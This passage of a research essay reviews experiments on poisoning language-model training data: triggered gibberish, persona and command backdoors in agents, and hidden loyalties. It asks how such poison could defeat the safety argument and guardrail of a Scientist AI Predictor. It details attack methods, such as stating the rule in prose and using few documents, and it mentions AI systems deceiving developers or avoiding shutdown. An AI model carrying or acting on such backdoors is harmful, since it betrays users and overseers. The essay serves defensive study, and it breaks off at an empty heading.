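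The model leaves out forgetting, which could in principle make the poison rate matter. If a language model forgot everything it had learned from one poisoned document before it met the next, it would never reach the threshold. With batches the size of Pythia's, about 500 training steps separated one poisoned document from the next in the largest standard run, compared with about 23 in the smallest. The largest model had about twenty times as many steps in which to forget, yet it didn't need more documents. Slow forgetting is plausible because the clean text never contradicts the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the backdoor faded only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

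Models forget other kinds of text much faster. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, each up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized nearly every kind of text less well when trained on the larger corpus. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model no longer retained them by the end of training. They conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, the opposite of the finding for backdoors.

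Part of the explanation is probably that the inserted texts resemble the rest of the corpus. A model predicts an inserted biography with much the same parameters it uses for all other biographies, so training on clean text keeps changing those predictions. Little else in the corpus resembles a rare trigger, so clean text has less effect on what the model predicts after it. Memorizing a passage also requires storing its specific tokens, whereas all 250 gibberish documents share one short rule, to produce gibberish after the trigger, and the model doesn't need to store the gibberish itself.

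These differences may not account for everything. The *Hubble* models were trained on up to 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, compared with at most twice that amount in the main poisoning experiment. Dilution might therefore also weaken backdoors in models trained on very large amounts of text for their size. Planting a rare-trigger backdoor in the two *Hubble* corpora would test this directly.

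### Why larger models have room for rare patterns

In 2024, Dillon Bowen and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and concluded that larger ones are more susceptible to poisoning. Size had a similar effect in the *Hubble* experiments, where the 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller one did.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and training tends to fill that space with whatever lowers the loss most per unit stored. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up a quarter of the training text or less, the model could recall almost none of them. At a share of 20%, they extended training until each biography had appeared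 about 3,000 times, but recall was still close to zero. Larger models began to recall the biographies at lower shares.

A high count is not enough by itself. A pattern that takes up a lot of a model's capacity has to be common enough to displace something else, so its share matters. The biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts, whereas a backdoor is a single rule, and every poisoned document adds to the value of learning it.

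The same reasoning predicts that as models and corpora grow together, the poison becomes more worth storing relative to the web text. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *M*<sup>−*a*</sup> (plus a constant), where *a* is a positive number. The benefit of using one more unit of capacity for web text then falls as *M*<sup>−(*a*+1)</sup>. Under Chinchilla-optimal training the corpus grows in proportion to the model, so the average benefit of learning a fixed number of poisoned documents falls only as *M*<sup>−1</sup>. Gu and colleagues did not test their theory on backdoors, but the prediction fits the poisoning experiment, in which the smallest model acquired its backdoor last.

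If the corpus grows while the model stays the same size, the average benefit of learning the poison falls but the value of learning the competing web text does not, so a backdoor should eventually stop being worth the model capacity it uses. The fourfold range that Souly and colleagues tested at a fixed model size may have been too narrow to reach that point.

A network also has to form an internal detector for the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solve a small case exactly. A single artificial neuron sorts inputs into two classes, and the attacker adds a trigger of adjustable strength to a fraction of the training examples and changes their labels. If the neuron's internal features are frozen, using a hundredth of the poison requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the features can adapt during training, the trigger only has to be about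 three times as strong, because the neuron can become a specialized detector for it. In both cases, the attack's effect on accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to the square of the poison fraction, so it is practically invisible when that fraction is small.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count. It helps explain why rare triggers are easy to learn, but they don't derive a constant count. They assume unlimited data, and their formulas depend on the poison fraction, so a smaller fraction still weakens the attack at a given trigger strength. It is also unclear what strength would mean for a trigger made of words.

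### Triggers that also occur in clean text

The argument from log loss depends on the trigger being absent from clean text. Suppose instead that a phrase occurs in clean text once in every 100 million tokens, and the attacker adds 250 documents that each contain it once. If nothing else in the context distinguishes the poisoned occurrences from the clean ones, the prediction that minimizes log loss gives the poisoned continuation a probability equal to the poisoned share of all occurrences of the phrase.

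| Size of corpus | Clean occurrences | Probability of the poisoned continuation | Documents needed for a probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 120 | 68% | 120 |
| 260 billion tokens | 2,600 | 9% | 2,600 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10,000 | 2% | 10,000 |

The number of documents needed now grows in proportion to the corpus, as the older percentage assumption implied. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a phrase that nobody else uses. The model might also learn to produce the poisoned continuation only when the phrase appears with some other feature of the poisoned documents, such as their style. This would weaken the attack for prompts that contain the phrase alone.

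The experiments with poisoned preferences resemble this case, because the competing names also occur in clean text. That would explain why preferences shifted gradually as the amount of poison increased. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a given poison rate also shifted preferences by roughly the same amount in pretrained models of different sizes.

Random corruption is the extreme case, in which the poison competes with clean text in every context. If a share *ε* of all tokens is random, the best predictor reserves that share of its probability for noise and gives each real token only 1 − *ε* of the probability it would otherwise have had. Perplexity on clean text therefore rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *ε*), which is a relative increase of about *ε* when *ε* is small, with no threshold. The power law that Halder and colleagues measured has no threshold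 either, but its exponent varied with model size and training length, so this simple calculation explains the gradual response but not its exact form.

Clean data can also be very effective against a planted trait that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in which one model picked up a bias from the outputs of another. Replacing a quarter of the training data with outputs from an unbiased model almost eliminated the effect.

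### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned number lists had no effect until the researchers added clean ones. This is a harder test of the account, because if clean text were irrelevant to a backdoor, adding more of it could never help the attacker.

The extra training that came with the larger dataset does not explain the effect. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture took, the model produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. In a separate series, they kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero with no poison, rose to 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all of them were. Removing the trigger from the prompts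 eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried.

The number lists are an unusual kind of poison because they contain no visible trace of the trait. The researchers found the same pattern with more conventional data:

| Poisoned data | Planted behaviour with the trigger | Poison only | With clean data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete bird names | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8% | 72% |
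| Answers that cheat on how a task is graded | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 7% | 16% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Error on digits that were never poisoned | 10% | 61% |

The misalignment result is the most relevant to safety and also the weakest. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, so the poison alone hardly changed its behaviour, and an inspector who tested only the poisoned examples would have found almost nothing. The trigger was a prompt that explicitly asked for the cheating. Some developers add such prompts during training so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the request and behaves normally otherwise. The model's misalignment rate did stay near its original level under an ordinary prompt.

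The clean data had to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. In the digit experiment, the helpful clean images showed the same digits as the poisoned ones, but with correct labels and no trigger. Adding the same number of images of other digits slightly reduced the error rate.

To explain the pattern, the researchers use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. In their model, a planted trait can become attached to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or to the trigger. Let *t* be the strength of its connection with the task and *g* the strength of its connection with the trigger. With *n*<sub>p</sub> poisoned and *n*<sub>c</sub> clean examples, training amounts to minimizing

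*n*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *t* − *g*)² + (*a* + *q* *n*<sub>c</sub>)*t*² + *c* *g*².

The poisoned examples contain both features and show the trait, so they require only that *t* and *g* add up to about 1. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push *t* towards zero. The factor *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to changing its response to each feature. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the task shapes the whole prompt and answer while the trigger is only a name. The solution for the trigger is

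*g* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*<sub>c</sub>)).

With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives *t* ≈ 0.96 and *g* ≈ 0.03. The language model has connected the trait with number lists, so the trait does not appear in an ordinary conversation that contains the trigger. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task changes the values to *t* ≈ 0.01 and *g* ≈ 0.76. This value of *g* is close to the 72% of triggered prompts that the language model answered in German, but the match is weak evidence for the mathematical model because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curves.

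A similar effect occurs in animal learning. If two cues always appear together before an outcome, an animal may associate the outcome mainly with one of them. If that cue then appears without the outcome, the association weakens, and the animal can come to respond mainly to the other cue.

The regression also links homeopathic learning to the near-constant count. As the amount of matching clean data grows, the last term in the formula vanishes and *g* approaches 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub>), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. With *c* = 1,500, the limit is 0.77 for 5,000 examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.03 for 50. Pretraining is probably always near this limit. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents began with ordinary text, and the rest of the corpus supplied billions of tokens of similar text without the trigger. With that much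 clean text for contrast, adding more neither helps nor hurts the attacker.

This extension to pretraining is untested, and the regression fails in some of the researchers' experiments. It predicts that training on poisoned examples alone produces only a weak connection with the trigger, however many examples there are. Yet a 4-billion-parameter model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The optimizer, which the regression leaves out, also mattered. When the researchers replaced a variant of Adam with plain gradient descent, which does not rescale its steps, the model never answered triggered prompts in German.

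## How far the result reaches beyond gibberish

Gibberish after a trigger is a nuisance but hardly a hidden aim. The implications of poisoning for the safety claim behind Scientist AI depend on what else a small number of documents can teach a model, and on how the planted behaviour changes with the situation.

### Responses, policies and goals

The simplest behavior a poison can install is a triggered response, in which the trigger produces the same kind of output whatever else the prompt contains. Gibberish is an example. A conditional policy is a rule whose output also depends on the situation. For example, a model that switches to German after the trigger has to continue each new passage sensibly, so nobody could write its output down in advance. A goal is an outcome that a system's actions promote across many situations, including by means absent from its training data.

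Suppose an attacker wants a software agent to favour one supplier. An agent with a triggered response would add the same advertisement to every answer. An agent with a conditional policy would write a recommendation suited to whatever the user wanted to buy. An agent with a goal would also change its methods. If its owner blocked recommendations, it might alter the price comparison instead, and if recommendations began to hurt the supplier's sales, it would stop making them. To tell a goal from a policy, a tester therefore has to create a situation where the usual behaviour no longer serves the supposed aim and see whether the agent finds a different behaviour that does.

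Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about future attacks, makes a similar distinction. It separates a hidden goal that a model always pursues, a hidden goal that a password switches on, and a password that only removes the model's safeguards. In the last case, the model follows whoever knows the password, and that person supplies the goal. Forethought considers this much less worrying than a hidden goal, though possibly much harder to defend against.

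A more sophisticated behaviour does not necessarily require more poison. In the earlier estimate based on description length, the number of poisoned documents needed depended on how much they had to add to what the model already knew. A model that can already write German has to learn only when to do so, which may be no harder than learning when to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

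### What survived post-training in 2024

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pretraining still works in a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and made 0.1% of the training text malicious. They then post-trained the models on clean data in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns to make the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

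Three of the four planted behaviours survived both stages: the gibberish backdoor, a bias in comparisons of facts and products that needed no trigger, and a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt. The prompt-repeating backdoor worked better in larger models. In those with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack could get out of a clean model. Repeating a prompt is a very simple conditional policy, since the output depends on the input but the rule is only to copy it.

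The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive post-training. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger still disrupted their answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but suggest that the models may also have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can measure this backdoor before post-training.

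Zhang and colleagues tested only the gibberish attack at lower poison rates, because the others were too weak. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. Their corpus had 100 billion tokens, so the threshold lies between 100,000 and a million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000), but they did not test whether it survived realistic post-training. The two ranges overlap, so a few hundred documents might be enough to plant a lasting gibberish backdoor, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

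Planted preferences can fade much more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that, at a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift in preference shrank after supervised fine-tuning from 18.6 points to 7.4 in a model with 65 million parameters, and from 19.0 points to 2.6 in one with 1.3 billion. When the poison was plain prose without conversation markers, no measurable shift remained in the larger model. The bias that Zhang and colleagues planted survived in larger models, so size alone can't explain the loss. The two experiments also used different post-training data.

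### A planted command in software agents

By 2026, developers were using language models as agents that run commands on a user's computer, which gives an attacker more to gain from a backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make such an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of three sizes from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. All the models in the main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned.

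The post-training was clean and closer to current practice than in 2024. It began with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, followed by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, in which a program checked the agent's work and rewarded success. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text, a certain kind of file path that could occur in the user's own request.

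| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three runs at the end of post-training, and some runs differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, the 32-try figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

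The 32-try figure makes sense for an attacker whose trigger will reach many agents many times and who needs only one of them to run the command. It is less useful for comparison with other poisoning experiments, which mostly report how often a single try succeeds. On a single try, the best attack in the table worked about half the time, and the rare string almost never worked.

The two measures together also show how unevenly the successes were distributed. In one run with the rare string and the largest model, 4.0% of single tries succeeded. If every prompt had offered the same chance, the share with at least one success in 32 tries would have been

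1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 73%.

The actual share of prompts on which the agent ever issued the command was 20%. On those prompts, it did so in about one try out of five. Something about the surrounding task evidently affected whether the backdoor worked.

The two triggers are hard to compare because the researchers tested them on different kinds of task. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any requests to download or install something. The tests without a trigger also used other kinds of task, so some of the 92.7% may be due to the setup requests and not to the file paths. But clean models never issued the command on any of the prompts, which shows that the poison was responsible.

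The agents learned to respond to a category of file paths, not just the paths in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model issued the command on 92.2% of prompts whose paths appeared in those documents and 92.0% of prompts whose paths did not. But the output was essentially one fixed command. The attacker could change the downloaded program at any time without changing the model's behavior. By the distinction above, this is a triggered response with serious consequences. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoning can plant commands that adapt to the state of the computer, or triggers that depend on a combination of conditions.

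Post-training made this backdoor more visible. Directly after pretraining, the rare string produced the command on 0.4% of prompts in the largest model, even with 32 tries. After supervised fine-tuning the figure was 13.1%, and later stages changed it little. According to the researchers, the rate was low at first because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed most of the effect.

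Larger models were also more vulnerable, the opposite of the pattern for planted preferences. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The difference may also arise because post-training changes how the model normally answers, including preferences that need no trigger, but clean post-training contains nothing that contradicts the association between a trigger and a command.

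### How many documents the command needed

A poison rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment, since each contained only about 200 tokens. Hu and colleagues tested whether fewer would work by repeating the attack on the largest model with the rare string and less poison, using one run for each amount. The model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents and for 1.4% with 2,500.

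The second figure corresponds to 14 of 1,000 prompts, or about 22 of 32,000 tries, a success rate of 0.07% per try. The same agent never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger, so the poison had a real but very small effect. A twentieth of the poison can't work better in general. The full 500,000 documents, 200 times as many as 2,500, produced the command on 20% of prompts with the same random seed.

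Because the main experiment used one corpus for every model size, it can't show whether the count or the rate of poisoned documents matters. An appendix describes further runs in which each model had its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus. Combined with the run on the largest model, they give three results for 50,000 documents and the rare string:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
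|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Success neither falls steadily down the table, as it should if only the poison rate mattered, nor stays about the same, as it should if only the number of poisoned documents mattered. Chance could explain much of the pattern, since three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% poison rate, differing only in their random seed, ended with success rates between 0.3% and 9.4%. The experiments neither confirm nor contradict the near-constant count for this behaviour.

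The runs in which 250 documents had no effect are also weaker evidence than they seem. At 200 tokens each, those documents contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poison in 250 gibberish documents. The 2,500-document run, with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, is a fairer comparison. A similar amount of poison reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, but the command backdoor was barely detectable after post-training. The tests differed in other ways, and only the command backdoor had to survive post-training. Still, the amount of poison needed seems to depend far more on the behaviour and the stage at which it is tested than on the size of the corpus.

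### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The poisoned documents in these results stated in ordinary prose, as a fact about how systems work, that the command goes with the trigger. They contained no examples of an agent misbehaving. Hu and colleagues compared them with a more traditional poison, sample conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command.

The statements worked much better than the demonstrations, even though the demonstrations look more like what the agent later has to do. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts after training on statements and on 3.2% after training on demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

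The researchers argue that demonstrations teach a habit of responding a certain way, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, while statements teach something more like a belief. Post-training teaches the agent to use its tools but never corrects the false belief, so the agent can still act on it in a format absent from the poisoned data.

The experiment does not isolate this cause. The attacker doesn't know which conversation format the developer will use, so the demonstrations came in 32 formats that all differed from the final one. They may have been weaker partly because they did not carry over well to a new format. The statements also came in a wider range of styles, which could have helped the model learn a general rule. The difference still suggests that earlier experiments with demonstrations, including the failed attempt by Zhang and colleagues to plant compliance with harmful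 requests, may have underestimated what a comparable amount of poison can do.

Anyone checking a corpus therefore needs to do more than search for examples of bad behaviour. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) went further and showed that pretraining can teach a model a behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. The paper used the method to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained on their data. The model again learned a particular secret response, not a goal. Stated rules can at least be read in the text, and contextualization would relabel them as somebody's claim.

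### Personas and broader dispositions

Fine-tuning is where a few hundred examples have come closest to changing a model's whole manner of behaving. The bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues produced the 19th-century persona with only 600 poisoned examples, mixed with 20,000 clean ones. A second, smaller model showed the persona in 77% of its answers to general questions with the trigger. That fell to 8% when the researchers reduced the poisoned examples to 100 and kept the total number of examples the same.

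The poisoned examples contained obsolete names of birds and nothing about how a 19th-century person would discuss other subjects. The model already had that knowledge from pretraining, so the examples only had to link the trigger to it. The model therefore learned a broad conditional policy from little data. In the experiment with cheating answers, about 190 poisoned examples out of 970 were enough to make misaligned answers more common under the triggering prompt.

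A persona could in principle include aims. Pretraining data contain many descriptions of people and fictional machines that pursue goals, and a trigger that selected such a character might lead an agent to act like that character. This seems the most plausible way for a small amount of poison to produce something like a goal. But Clarke and colleagues tested only answers to separate questions. They did not test whether a model would work towards an outcome over many steps or find a new method when the first one failed.

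Attempts to change a model's general disposition in pretraining have used far more text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. For one model, they added roughly 7.4 million documents in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. That is about 30,000 times as many documents as in the gibberish attack.

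The effect was small. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned one 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On questions for which the researchers had not generated documents, both models chose the misaligned action 40% of the time. After post-training, the model with the added documents was less misaligned than the one without, but Tice and colleagues also describe other ways of adding such text that had a lasting effect.

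Documents about well-behaved AI systems had a much larger effect, reducing misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on the questions without matching documents. So pretraining text can shift a broad disposition, but these runs don't show how little text would be enough, because they all used about the same large amount. The runs also measured which of two described actions a model would choose, and a model can choose the power-seeking option in a questionnaire without being able or disposed to seek power over a long task.

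In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to have a hidden tendency to favour a particular person under certain conditions. The paper calls this an objective, but defines it as a measurable increase in outputs that favour the person when those conditions hold, which a conditional policy would also satisfy. The experiment supports the idea that training can install a selective loyalty, but it is not evidence that a few hundred web documents could do so.

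### Which behaviours have near-constant evidence

Few experiments have varied the number of poisoned documents separately from the amount of clean data, and even fewer have also put the models through ordinary post-training.

| Planted behaviour | Kind | Evidence for a near-constant count | After ordinary post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Response | Yes, in pretraining | Survived at a poison rate of 0.001% |
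| Switching to German | Policy | Yes, in resumed pretraining and fine-tuning | Not tested |
| Complying with harmful requests | Policy | Yes, in fine-tuning | No measurable survival from pretraining |
| Issuing a fixed command | Response | Inconclusive in pretraining; some support in fine-tuning from Pallakonda and colleagues | Survived at 0.1%, with a trace at 0.0005% |
| Repeating the prompt | Policy | Not tested | Survived at 0.1% |
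| Adopting a persona | Policy | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence includes some conditional policies, but only those that switch on an ability the model already has. A model that complies with harmful requests after a trigger writes a different answer to each request, but it only has to learn from the poisoned documents when not to refuse. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to bypass safeguards or plant faults in code than to produce gibberish.

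None of these experiments shows that a small number of documents can instill a goal, in pretraining or in fine-tuning. They give little reason to think it impossible, because almost none of them tested for one. A proper test would have to plant documents meant to instill a goal, vary their number and the size of the corpus, and then put the trained agent in situations where the planted behaviour and the goal call for different actions.

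To make a Predictor fail as a guardrail, an attacker would only need it to give a low estimate of harm after a trigger, which does not require planting a goal.

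## Whether a curated corpus fixes what a predictor learns

The argument that a Scientist AI Predictor will have no hidden aims rests on four premises. First, the training objective has a single best solution, the posterior. Second, the prior and the dataset that determine the posterior are neutral. Third, training brings the Predictor close to the posterior. Fourth, the Predictor's remaining errors could do serious harm only if many of them were coordinated, and such errors are rare and not rewarded in training. Poisoned documents break the second premise because they make the dataset no longer neutral. The objective still has a single best solution, but the poisoned documents change what it is.

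### A single best solution

Bengio and colleagues write the posterior after *n* records as

*P*<sub>*n*</sub>(·) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(· | *D*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the prior and *D*<sub>*n*</sub> the dataset. Training minimizes an objective *J*, which measures how far the Predictor's answers are from this posterior. They don't commit to a formula for *J*, but they require it to be zero when the answer to every question equals the posterior probability, and positive in all other cases.

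A Predictor at the minimum of *J* has no freedom in its answers. In the coin example the answer is 56%, and a Predictor that gave 40% to discourage somebody from betting would have a positive *J*. Any aim that changed even one answer would keep the Predictor from reaching the minimum.

The requirement applies only to answers, and many different parameter settings can produce the same answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in its natural-language explanations. At the exact minimum, however, these beliefs would not affect any answer, so they could do no harm through the answers.

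A unique minimum isn't enough to make a predictor safe, because the prior and the data determine what the solution at that minimum contains. Log loss on a fixed corpus also has one best prediction for every context that occurs in the corpus, yet in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio counts this kind of training among the causes of misbehaviour in today's AI agents. He points out that people pursuing goals wrote the training text, so the patterns a model learns from it include those goals.

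### Neutral starting beliefs and neutral data

The prior is meant to be broad and to favour no outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest one that gives more probability to causal models with shorter descriptions. A causal model here is a program that specifies how each fact depends on others. Updating on the records then changes each model's probability only according to how well the model explains them.

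They make this precise with a symmetry. Suppose a future event depends on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Swapping "heads" and "tails" throughout the future leaves the prior unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers also stay the same under every such swap.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend partly on the Predictor's published forecast. To steer the number to 7, the forecasts would have to push it up from below 7 and down from above. Such forecasts treat 7 differently from −7, so the symmetry rules them out. The symmetry still allows forecasts that steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

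Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant. The proof uses the symmetry of the prior and that the dataset lies in the past. It doesn't depend on who wrote the data or why, so the posterior from a poisoned corpus is also consequence-invariant.

The safety case also requires that nobody has constructed the data so that deploying the posterior will have a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues believe that selecting data in this way would be difficult, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They place such attacks outside their analysis, but acknowledge the assumption by listing a neutral prior and dataset among the four ingredients of the full safety case.

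The posterior depends on more than the data. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an outside critique of the earlier proposal, objects that observation without action cannot reveal the correct causal model. If two things always occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. This matters for a guardrail because it has to predict what an action would cause.

The posterior is still well defined despite this objection. When the data fit two causal models equally well, the prior determines how much probability each receives, and the resulting uncertainty should make the guardrail more cautious. Some assumptions also narrow the choice, such as the one Bengio and colleagues build into their models, that causes come before their effects. But the objection does show that "fixed by the data" is shorthand for "fixed by the data and the prior".

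### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A real Predictor will only approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that it gets closer as training continues. They show in an appendix that the system is safe in the limit if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe. Their main theorem is about Predictors that have not reached that limit.

The designers first choose a harmful event *H*, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

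Now sort all the Predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands by their value of *J*. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. Training makes some Predictors within a band more likely than others, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which it raises the dangerous share of a band. The theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

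If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. The proof is short because the bound holds in each band and therefore on average over all of them. Showing that the two factors are small is harder, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly.

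The case for a small *R*<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

(10<sup>−2</sup>)<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

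They call the 1% figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. Bengio (2025) gives a similar calculation for the board game Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that predates the paper. If only one move in a hundred is good, a player who moves at random has a 10<sup>−200</sup> chance of making 100 good moves in a row.

These calculations treat errors as independent, so they are a poor guide to errors with a common cause. A single rule, such as "give a low estimate of harm whenever this phrase appears", could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. If that rule takes 500 nats to describe, as assumed earlier for a backdoor rule, a prior based on description length would give it a probability of e<sup>−500</sup>, or about 10<sup>−217</sup>. That is tiny, but more than 19,000 orders of magnitude larger than the estimate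 for independent errors. Neither figure is an estimate of *R*<sub>shell</sub>, because random initialization does not draw rules according to their description length. The comparison only shows how much the result depends on assuming independence.

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues identify a related weakness in their argument for rarity, which could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions along which a great many networks differ with almost no effect on *J*. A rare trigger is a plausible example, since changing the answers that follow it hardly affects the average over all questions.

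The case for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that training contains no signal about which Predictors are dangerous. The training program responds only to things like the size and direction of the errors on its data, which would point towards the dangerous Predictors only by accident. If someone had planted poisoned documents in the corpus, a connection between the training signal and a dangerous rule would be deliberate.

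Bengio and colleagues also propose that testers try to refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small by searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would disprove the claim, but they note that finding none would not prove it. This caution matters especially for backdoors, because a search without the trigger would miss them.

### Two corpora that differ in 250 documents

Suppose a curator receives one of two corpora, each 260 billion tokens long, and does not know which. The clean corpus contains only ordinary text. The poisoned one is identical except that somebody has replaced 250 documents, about 1.6 millionths of the text, with documents that attach a false reassurance to an otherwise unused phrase.

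Two ideal next-token predictors, one trained on each corpus, would have almost the same loss on new ordinary text. But after the phrase, the predictor trained on the poisoned corpus would continue with the false reassurance, while the other would have to generalize from similar phrases.

The same thing can happen to a posterior. If two hypotheses differ only in what they imply about the phrase, their posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied, for each record, by the ratio of the probabilities they give that record. The ratio is 1 when both predict the record equally well. This is true of almost every record in the corpus, however large the corpus is, so the odds depend on the prior and the 250 documents.

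The clean and poisoned corpora each have a unique ideal predictor, so each corpus fixes its predictor's answers. But only the predictor trained on clean data answers as the curators intended. The curators need a guarantee of those intended answers, and the uniqueness of the minimum doesn't provide one.

A Predictor that reaches a poisoned target differs from one that misses a clean target, even if the two give the same wrong answer:

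| | Trained on the clean corpus, with an error after the phrase | Trained on the poisoned corpus, with no error relative to its target |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of harm after the phrase | Too low | Too low |
| Value of *J* | Slightly above zero | Zero |
| Effect of further training | Tends to correct the answer | Preserves the answer |
| Does the bound address it? | Yes | No |

If a Predictor trained on the poisoned corpus gave the right answer after the phrase, its *J* would be above zero, and further training would push it towards the wrong answer. Better accuracy reduces chance errors, but here it makes the Predictor reproduce the poison more faithfully.

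### What happens to the guardrail

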